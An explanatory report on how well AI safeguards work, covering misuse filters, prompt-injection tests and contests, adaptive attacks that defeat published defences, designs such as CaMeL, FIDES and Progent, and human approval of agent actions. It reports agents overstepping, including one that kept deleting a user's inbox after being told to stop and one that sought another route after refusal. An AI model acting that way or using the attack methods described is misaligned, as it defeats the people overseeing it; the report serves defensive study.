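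Filters have trouble distinguishing general knowledge from practical help, and the same problem makes test results hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues graded answers by comparing them with a list of facts that an unprotected model would give. Many of the highest-scoring answers were long collections of technical background, which the researchers considered much less useful than the scores implied.

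As with prompt injection filters, false alarms mostly affect people whose work resembles what the filter blocks. In the 2025 tests, refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their other classifiers did. A low overall refusal rate can hide this. If 1% of a service's requests concern advanced biology or chemistry, and all the refusals fall among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that 5% of those requests are refused. A biologist who sends 20 such requests a day could then expect about one refusal a day, though some refusals would presumably be justified.

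Security work is probably harder still to filter, because a request to find a flaw in a program can be identical whether the person wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. AISI suggests that misuse is easier to block when the subject has few harmless applications, which may partly explain why protection has improved most for biological weapons. A provider could relax its filters for researchers whose identity and employer it has checked, but it would then depend on those checks and on the researchers keeping their accounts secure.

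### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs its own model can make every prompt pass through a filter. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the user controls the software and can leave the filter out. AISI adds that people can cheaply remove the refusals that a developer trained into such a model, and that the developer can't repair weaknesses in copies already downloaded. A filter can still help an honest company that runs an open-weight model. The email assistant's owner, for example, might use one to control what employees ask.

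Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective for open-weight protein models and left their other abilities intact. However, the protection did not necessarily survive further training, which anyone with the weights can do.

Open-weight models are also catching up with closed models sooner. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A filter on a leading model therefore limits access to a dangerous ability only until an unfiltered model has the same ability.

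### Is it useful to raise an attacker's costs?

The usual reply to these limits is that a safeguard can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Many people who would try a forbidden request once won't spend seven hours on it, and most couldn't invent a new jailbreak even if they did. Each failed attempt also gives the provider a chance to notice and suspend the account. Someone who gets an answer still has to check whether it is correct.

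This argument is strongest for impulsive or unskilled users. Seven hours is very little for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon, and such a group could hire someone with the necessary skill. An expert can also share a jailbreak with many people who could never have found it themselves. Once it is shared, how quickly the provider discovers and blocks it matters as much as how long it took to find. Tests that hold the filter fixed, like Anthropic's public challenge, don't measure how quickly the provider responds.

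Attackers can also choose among models. If two leading models can give the same dangerous help, and one costs over $14,000 to jailbreak and the other $58, the stronger filter does little to stop someone willing to switch. The filter makes more difference when only the better-defended model can give that help.

AISI makes a more modest case for filters. It argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to obtain. Defenders can use this delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to repair software, prepare public services and pass laws. For cyberattacks, the recent gap between closed and open-weight models suggests a buffer of roughly four to seven months, or less if a poorly defended commercial model acquires the ability sooner.

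## Do filters stop instructions hidden in documents and web pages?

Filters stop some of the attacks that outsiders hide in documents and web pages, such as an email to the user or a product review that a shopping agent looks up. The attacks they stop are mostly copies of known ones. An attacker who can test a message and revise it gets past most filters most of the time.

### Why the same sentence can be harmless or hostile

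A stranger's request to send out a contract is an attack if the user asked only for a summary. But if the same request comes from a client, and the user has told the assistant to give the client whatever they need, the assistant should probably follow it.

A filter that reads only the request has to treat identical requests the same way, whether they are legitimate or come from an attacker. Suppose the same request arrives in 100 emails, and an attacker wrote one of them. The filter can pass all 100 and miss the attack, or block all 100 and stop 99 legitimate requests. A better classifier can't solve this, because the request is worded the same way in every email.

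Some cases remain unclear even when a filter has information about who wrote the text and what the user asked for. Criminals can forge a sender's address or take over a colleague's account, and users often give vague instructions. Many tasks also require an agent to follow instructions from someone other than the user. For example, a coding agent that installs a program has to follow the developer's instructions. AgentDyn, one of the tests used in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful third-party instructions in tasks such as shopping and work on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a filter that blocked every instruction in outside text would do badly on it.

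### AgentDojo, the usual test

Researchers often test defences against prompt injection in *AgentDojo*, a simulated environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for the purpose. It has four settings: an office workspace (with email, calendar and files), the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 27 attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to an outsider. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. AgentDojo now has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

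In each case, the software puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email, and lets the agent work. Ordinary program code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as a judge, because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

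AgentDojo's attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because a defence that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect. In 2024, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a detector cut this to 8%.

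These results came from general-purpose attacks that were not tailored to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is "extremely easy" to build a weak defence that stops any one specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks. Several developers nevertheless reported results only on its built-in fixed attacks.

### What happened when attackers adapted

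In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. The developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
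|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt, such as markers around trusted text or a repeat of the user's request | Spotlighting, over 95%; Prompt Sandwiching, over 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96%; Circuit Breakers, 100% |
| Separate filters | Prompt Guard 2, 94%; Protect AI, 90%; Model Armor, 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Checks that rely on something the attacker doesn't know | DataSentinel, over 80%; MELON, 95% |

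RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. DataSentinel's figure, for example, is how accurately the protected model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. That accuracy was about as high as with no defence.

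All the attacks worked in a loop of proposing a text, checking the system's response and revising the most promising attempts. In the search attack, a language model revised the text, with up to 800 tries per test case. Against a filter, it received the filter's score and whether the text had been flagged. For another attack, the researchers trained a model to write the attacks, giving it 32 sessions of five tries for each example. A third method needed access to the target model's internal calculations, and the researchers used it only on RPO.

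They gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, rather than how much computation that would take. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because a model trained to attack sometimes learned to raise its score without achieving anything.

Knowing how a defence works helped attackers but was not essential. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker was not told about MELON and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret would have stopped only about a fifth of the successful attacks.

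In a contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants together beat all 40 challenges, which were based on AgentDojo. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and learned whether each attempt had worked, but they did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

On the 29 test cases that both people and the search attack tried, people succeeded in all of them and the search in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because a case counted as a success if any one person succeeded, and up to several hundred had tried. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

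### Results for the four filters

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack against each filter on 80 test cases from AgentDojo. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a template that came with AgentDojo. The number of tries is the median for cases where the search succeeded.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Tries before first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
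|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was the hardest filter to get past, perhaps partly because it blocked so much. The agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. In Liu's tests, which held false alarms to 1%, PIGuard caught hardly any of AgentDojo's injections. Nasr and colleagues likewise doubt that the filters would still show their small signs of robustness if tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

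The filters also slowed attacks, raising the median number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 46. That is a small obstacle for a program that can make hundreds of tries automatically. Adaptive attacks also got past combinations of several filters.

With the newer GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never worked, even without a filter, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. PIGuard cut this to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, while Prompt Guard 2 made no difference. A developer who had tested only with the fixed attack would have concluded that the agent needed no protection.

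Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business messages, with no clear sign of harm or of an attempt to override the user. A filter could catch them only by also flagging many genuine messages. The request to send a contract posed the same problem, and more training examples won't necessarily solve it.

The researchers left out one group of defences, which set the agent's actions before it reads any outside text. Their design would have prevented most of the attacks in the test. The results therefore show weaknesses only in defences meant to recognise or resist hostile text.

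### Coding assistants as attackers

Adapting an attack to a defence used to require an expert to study the defence closely. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, used AI coding assistants such as Claude Code instead. The assistants read the code of three defences: DataSentinel, MELON, and DRIFT, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules. They found hidden prompts and assumptions, then wrote new attacks in plain language that raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

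This makes secrecy even less useful as a protection. An attacker can't learn DataSentinel's random string from its code, but the code shows what the check looks for. However, a team could have the same coding assistants attack its filter before publishing it, which would cost much less than a public contest.

### What public contests have found

Contests show how well agents resist attacks from many people with different ideas. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of adaptive attacks from a public contest against an email assistant. Developers can use such a dataset to test a filter on more inventive attacks than a template provides, but the recorded attacks do not adapt to later defences.

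*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a much larger contest, covering many kinds of agent, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Indirect injection succeeded far more often than direct attacks by the user, with average rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. Both averages are higher than the overall rate, presumably because they leave out some of the attempts. When the researchers used a selection of the attacks and allowed ten tries for each forbidden behaviour, the success rate approached 100% for most models.

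The most detailed results on indirect injection come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent both take the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, an email assistant had to mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary.

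Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were 4.8% for agents that call tools, 3.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.5% for coding agents. These figures understate how often agents did something harmful, because they leave out most attacks the user could have noticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

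Although the success rate per attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 was low, participants made about 12,000 attempts and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model tested, against the other models. Depending on the model, between 44% and 81% of them succeeded. None of the selected attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who beats a strong model can therefore probably attack many products, but an attacker who practises on a weak model may learn little about a strong one.

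### Gains from training and gains from filters

The contests mostly tested the models themselves. Measuring what a filter adds requires testing the same model with and without it. Anthropic has published some results of this kind in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and in a statement on its browser agent. Its "safeguards" may include more than filters, so the difference in results is the most that filters could have contributed.

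| Model, type of agent and attacker's tries | Attacks succeed against the model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, 100 tries per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control, up to 200 tries | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, browser | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, browser | 0.7% | 0% |

The first row comes from Anthropic, which counted the share of individual attacks that worked. An earlier set of safeguards cut the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, so the quality of the safeguards mattered far more than their presence. VentureBeat reports the screen-control results from the Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, gives the last two rows. The browser rates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are so far apart that the tests must have differed in difficulty or in what they counted,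 so the rates are better compared across each row than between those two models.

Safeguards prevented about nine tenths of the otherwise successful attacks on the Opus 4.6 browser agent, but only about a quarter of those on the agent that controlled a screen. A company can't assume that a filter that works in one product will work as well in another. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempted attacks without any safeguards.

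Repeated attempts made attacks on the screen-control agent much more likely to succeed. Without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% for a single attempt to 78.6% after 200. If each attempt had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and in about a fifth of them all 200 attempts failed.

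Changing the model had a larger effect than adding safeguards. Without safeguards, the success rate of attacks on the browser agent fell from 80.4% for Opus 4.6 to 0.7% for Mythos Preview, or one success in 148. In screen control, the success rate for a single attempt fell from 17.8% to 0.4%. When a model resists attacks this well, a filter can prevent few additional successful attacks, but it can still block harmless text.

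Later models have kept most of this progress. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack worked on Claude Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the Arena, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

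Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. The choice of attacker matters more than this statistical uncertainty. Anthropic describes the attacker in its earlier browser tests as a program that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. Such an attacker is adaptive, but it may miss a new approach. GPT-5 Mini's results were 0% on a fixed attack and 75% on an adaptive one, which is a reason for independent experts to spend weeks testing the newest models too.

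### Are the attackers in these tests realistic?

A developer could fairly object that real attackers lack these advantages. Someone who emails a company's assistant doesn't see the filter's score, the agent's tool calls or the rest of the conversation. They may never learn whether the message worked, and hundreds of failed attempts could alert the company. Participants in the Arena saw the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as rates of real attacks.

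Nasr and colleagues reply that defenders should assume the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, a long-standing principle of computer security. A defence that fails only against well-informed attackers is still inadequate, because its owner can't choose who attacks.

The principle is easier to accept because attackers can often get this access legally. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard, test messages privately and see the scores. Anyone can also open an account with a commercial email assistant and attack their own mailbox until something works. The victim's company then receives only the finished message and none of the failed attempts. The search attack also needed a median of only 21 to 46 tries per success, which is far from unlimited.

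The objection is stronger for a private system. If a company has trained its own filter and gives outsiders no access, an attacker has to practise on a similar system and hope the attack also works on the real one. The Arena's replays suggest this can fail completely or work most of the time, depending on which model the attacker practised on. Limiting repeated messages from one sender would also help.

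The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company deciding whether a filter alone is enough to let an assistant send confidential files should look at the adaptive tests, because one determined attacker could cause the harm. Those tests would mislead a company trying to estimate how many hostile emails will succeed next month. That estimate requires records of real attacks.

### What a filter does against copied attacks

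Many attackers will copy a text that worked for someone else and send it unchanged to as many people as possible. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and can block some of these attacks, so filters are a useful but limited part of a defence.

How well a filter stops hidden instructions depends on the filter and its settings. In the test with a fixed attack template, PIGuard stopped every attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Protect AI stopped half, but with either filter the model completed far fewer tasks. Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor stopped hardly any attacks, although the template had been public since 2024. Prompt Guard 2 did much better on AgentDojo in Liu's tests, probably in part because he tuned its threshold. A company that installs a filter without tuning it may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

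A filter is most useful when many attacks share the same wording. In the Arena, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. A provider that had seen one could have updated its filter to block the rest. The participant would then have had to find new wording, and the filter's value would have depended on whether that took longer than the update.

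## What protects a system when an attack gets past the filter?

Limits outside the model can still protect a system, because an attacker who deceives the model gains only what the surrounding software lets the model do. In its strict sense, security-by-design assumes that some attack will deceive the model. The developer works out in advance what a deceived model could do and removes every power that its job doesn't require, a principle security engineers call least privilege.

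When an attack gets past the filter, the system needs limits enforced by software that the model can't override. A ban written into the assistant's instructions isn't enough. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) reports that such rules stopped four direct attacks on every model tested, but worked inconsistently against an indirect one. Instructions can fail even without an attacker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

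### Three things a data thief needs

An outsider can steal data through the email assistant only if it has access to private data, reads text the outsider wrote, and can send data out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with all three. A user asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

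A stranger's email can make a manager's AI assistant leak private messages only if the assistant can open those messages, reads the stranger's instruction, and can send messages to the thief. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. If the assistant can open only the stranger's email, it has no private messages to leak. If it reads only messages from colleagues, it won't receive the stranger's instruction unless a colleague forwards it. If the software lets it write only to the manager, it can't send the stolen message to the thief.

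Restricting recipients barely limits the assistant's usefulness here, because the user has already named the only recipient. But the developer has to block every other way of sending data out, including web searches, since a search can carry private text to an outside site. These measures prevent only data theft, so an attacker could still trick the assistant into deleting mail or writing a false summary.

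Many useful tasks need all three. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are designs that let an assistant have them while controlling how it combines them.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the email

A team led by Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, published CaMeL in 2025. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. Following the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

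1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not Bob's email, and writes a short program. The program finds the email, extracts the document's name, fetches the document and sends it to Bob.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return the document's name.
3. The interpreter stores the name and the document with tags that record where each came from and who may read it.
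4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against policies written in code.

A hostile instruction in the email could make the quarantined model return the name of the salary list, but it couldn't add a step to the program or change the recipient. If the salary list's tag doesn't list Bob as a reader, a suitable policy stops the message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) supports this kind of design with a mathematical proof that changing untrusted data can't change any value the system's checks treat as trusted.

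According to *SoK* (2026), CaMeL's guarantee relies on a trustworthy request and correct policies, and several transfers that are each permitted could still add up to a leak. An outsider might also infer a secret from how the program behaves (a side channel), for example from whether it stops with an error. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent false summaries.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. They also report that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. Developers must describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the planner writes its program before it receives any (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

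### FIDES labels information

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one email, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both:

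{Ann, Bob, Cara} ∩ {Bob, Cara, Dan} = {Bob, Cara}

If either email is untrusted, so is the summary.

Software then enforces rules based on the labels. One rule allows an action with consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another allows the assistant to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The first rule would soon block a simple agent from taking such actions, because reading one stranger's email makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planning model only the name. The planner can have a quarantined model summarise "email 1" and then send the summary to the manager, without reading the email or the summary.

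Unlike CaMeL's planner, the one in FIDES can decide its next step as it goes. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting that an email requests, the quarantined model can answer a yes-or-no question about whether there is such a request. An attacker might cause a false "yes", but can't fit an instruction into it. (Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their tests.)

In those tests, which used a fixed AgentDojo attack and GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its rules switched off, and none on FIDES with them on. Hiding untrusted text thus stopped most of the attacks, and adding the rules stopped the rest.

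Averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks when there was no attack, and FIDES with its rules on completed only 50%. Many of the failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the hidden data more skilfully and completed more tasks. Computing can also be expensive. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model costs of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES on the same 17 computer tasks.

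FIDES guarantees that data won't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An outsider who can watch which tools the assistant calls might still infer something about the data. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

### Progent restricts each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks each tool call against a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. One task on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the assistant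 has looked up the user's Slack name, a further update limits posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, but the attempt fails because no rule allows the assistant to send email.

The danger is that a hostile email could persuade the model that writes the rules to add a harmful one. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

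*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An update to the policy needs approval if it would allow anything that the old policy didn't. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, makes this comparison, so the wording of an email can't affect the result. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% while keeping the agent about as useful. For this test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every request, so it lacked the meaningful user approval that Progent's guarantee depends on. The 1.0% is therefore mostly evidence that the language model wrote good rules. When people reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed the reviewers were highly aware of security.

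Progent checks which tool the assistant calls and with what arguments, but doesn't track where the content came from. It doesn't cover attacks that use only permitted actions or that only change the text of an answer. For example, if the assistant is allowed to write to Alice, a hostile email might get it to send her the wrong file. Progent's main practical advantage is that a company can place it between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent.

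### What happened when testers adapted an attack to Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe criticised the evidence for all these designs, objecting that developers had validated them on fixed attacks. Many filters had also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. The criticism is fair in general but overstated for Progent. As Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge, Shi and colleagues had themselves tried three adaptive attacks on it, with success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

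Narisetty and colleagues propose a tougher protocol, in which the attacker knows the rules and can repeatedly revise the text. The attacker may also forge the source of data, persuade the user to approve an action or look for side channels. Their experiment covered much less. They handwrote one attack that presented the harmful action as routine and already authorised, hoping that Progent's rule-writing model would permit it. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three of AgentDojo's settings, and averaged three runs.

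| Setting | Attacks succeed without Progent | Fixed attack with Progent | Adapted attack with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adapted attack, but that attack was probably weak. The researchers suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to follow it. The workspace results don't show whether Progent works, because the small model did not act on the attacks there even without protection. It is still unknown whether Progent would withstand the long automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran against filters.

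Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to about 26%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls with it. Shi and colleagues had found little loss with GPT-4o, so the loss may depend heavily on how capable the model is.

### A fixed rule for what leaves the system

A much simpler safeguard is to search each answer for text that must not get out. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's hidden instructions. An attacking model then sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, keeping and rewriting the most successful. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks.

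Each of five defences, used alone, eventually allowed a nearly complete leak. Checks on the user's input failed in round 39 and security rules in the instructions in round 49. Marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84, ranking the developer's instructions above the user's until round 247, and placing security rules at both the start and end of the instructions until round 277. None had failed completely by round 25, so a short test would have made them look much safer than they were.

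The output filter blocked any answer containing passages from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on configurations that included it. The filter is separate code that compares strings, so an attacker's prompt can't change its rules. Its task is also much easier than an input filter's, because it needs to recognise only a few known secrets.

This was a narrow goal, and the test favoured the filter because both the filter and the scoring looked for exact matches. A reworded or encoded secret would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also didn't measure how many harmless answers the filter blocked. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing.

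Their claim that only output filtering held also needs qualifying. With all the other defences combined but no output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks revealed something, but the worst leak scored 0.10. Even one complete secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret appeared in exact form.

A fixed output rule for the email assistant would have the same limits as a data-loss tool. It could catch a known password but not a reworded confidential plan, and it wouldn't stop the assistant from deleting a file.

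### Can a restricted agent still be useful?

The main objection to these designs is that they stop an agent from looking at a situation and working out what to do next, which is what makes a general agent valuable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 60 tasks that an agent can't fully plan in advance. For example, an online shop might ask the agent to log in before paying, and a login code might then arrive by email. The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a fixed attack.

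| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 21% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (filter) | 58% | 15% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 12% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 25% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 37% | 1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little because it completed no tasks with any of the four main models. Progent completed between 3% and 25%, compared with 10% to 60% for undefended agents. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to choose the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. CaMeL's good results on AgentDojo are consistent with its failure on these tasks, because only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to plan as it goes. In *DRIFT* (2025), CaMeL completed none of those six.

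AgentDyn's results warrant some caution, partly because several of its researchers also developed DRIFT, which did best among the designs that restrict an agent's actions. The researchers also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which CaMeL can use when a rule blocks an action. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each setting. A developer willing to write these policies might get better results, though a plan fixed in advance would still suit these tasks poorly.

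Strict limits reduce an assistant's usefulness more for some jobs than for others. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must read data to know what to do next, which was true of 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. An assistant that summarises its user's mail can work under strict limits, but one that is supposed to do whatever incoming emails ask can't, because its job is to take instructions from outsiders.

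### Do people read what they approve?

A common compromise is to ask a person to confirm risky actions before an agent takes them. Official guidance recommends this for actions with a high impact. Some designs, such as RTBAS as described in *PACE* (2026), also ask the user when automatic checks can't establish that an action is safe. If the person always chose correctly, the agent could do open-ended work without giving outsiders control.

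People often approve dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, people stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax, a company that summarised Anthropic's results. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most manual approval with that classifier, which is itself a model that an attacker could try to deceive.

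Yan found better but still weak supervision among 113 people without a software background. They oversaw a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The group that had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. They were fairly selective, approving an unrequested call to confirm a flight 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. The assistant overstepped without an attacker's involvement. An attacker would presumably try to make a harmful action look like the call to confirm a flight.

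Letting people set rules in advance didn't help. Another group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action. Both groups still felt that they had a lot of control.

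Poorly designed approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent tried another way.

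Confirmation is therefore more promising when requests are rare and specific. Progent's 6% figure suggests that software can make most permission decisions without asking the user. The email assistant could reply to known colleagues freely and ask only before sending a confidential file to a new address. The request should name the file and the recipient. The software displaying it should take both from the actual tool call, because a deceived model might describe the action falsely.

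## Can a scan find malicious code or a backdoor inside a model?

Singapore's call for tools to find "malicious codes" in a model could mean malware in the file or a backdoor in the weights, and a company would want to check a downloaded model for both. Scanners catch most known malware but often raise many false alarms, and a file format that holds only data removes most of the risk. Backdoors are much harder to find. Some methods detect simple ones in small and medium-sized language models, but no test can show that a large model has none.

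### Why opening a model file can run code

Developers save a trained model as a file, which other people's software uses to rebuild the model. Many who use PyTorch, a popular library for building models, save them in pickle, a general format of the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and these instructions can import and call functions. This lets developers save almost anything, including a model's structure and custom parts, but it also lets an attacker add a call that runs commands on the computer of anyone who opens the file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that Python's own documentation warns against opening untrusted pickle files.

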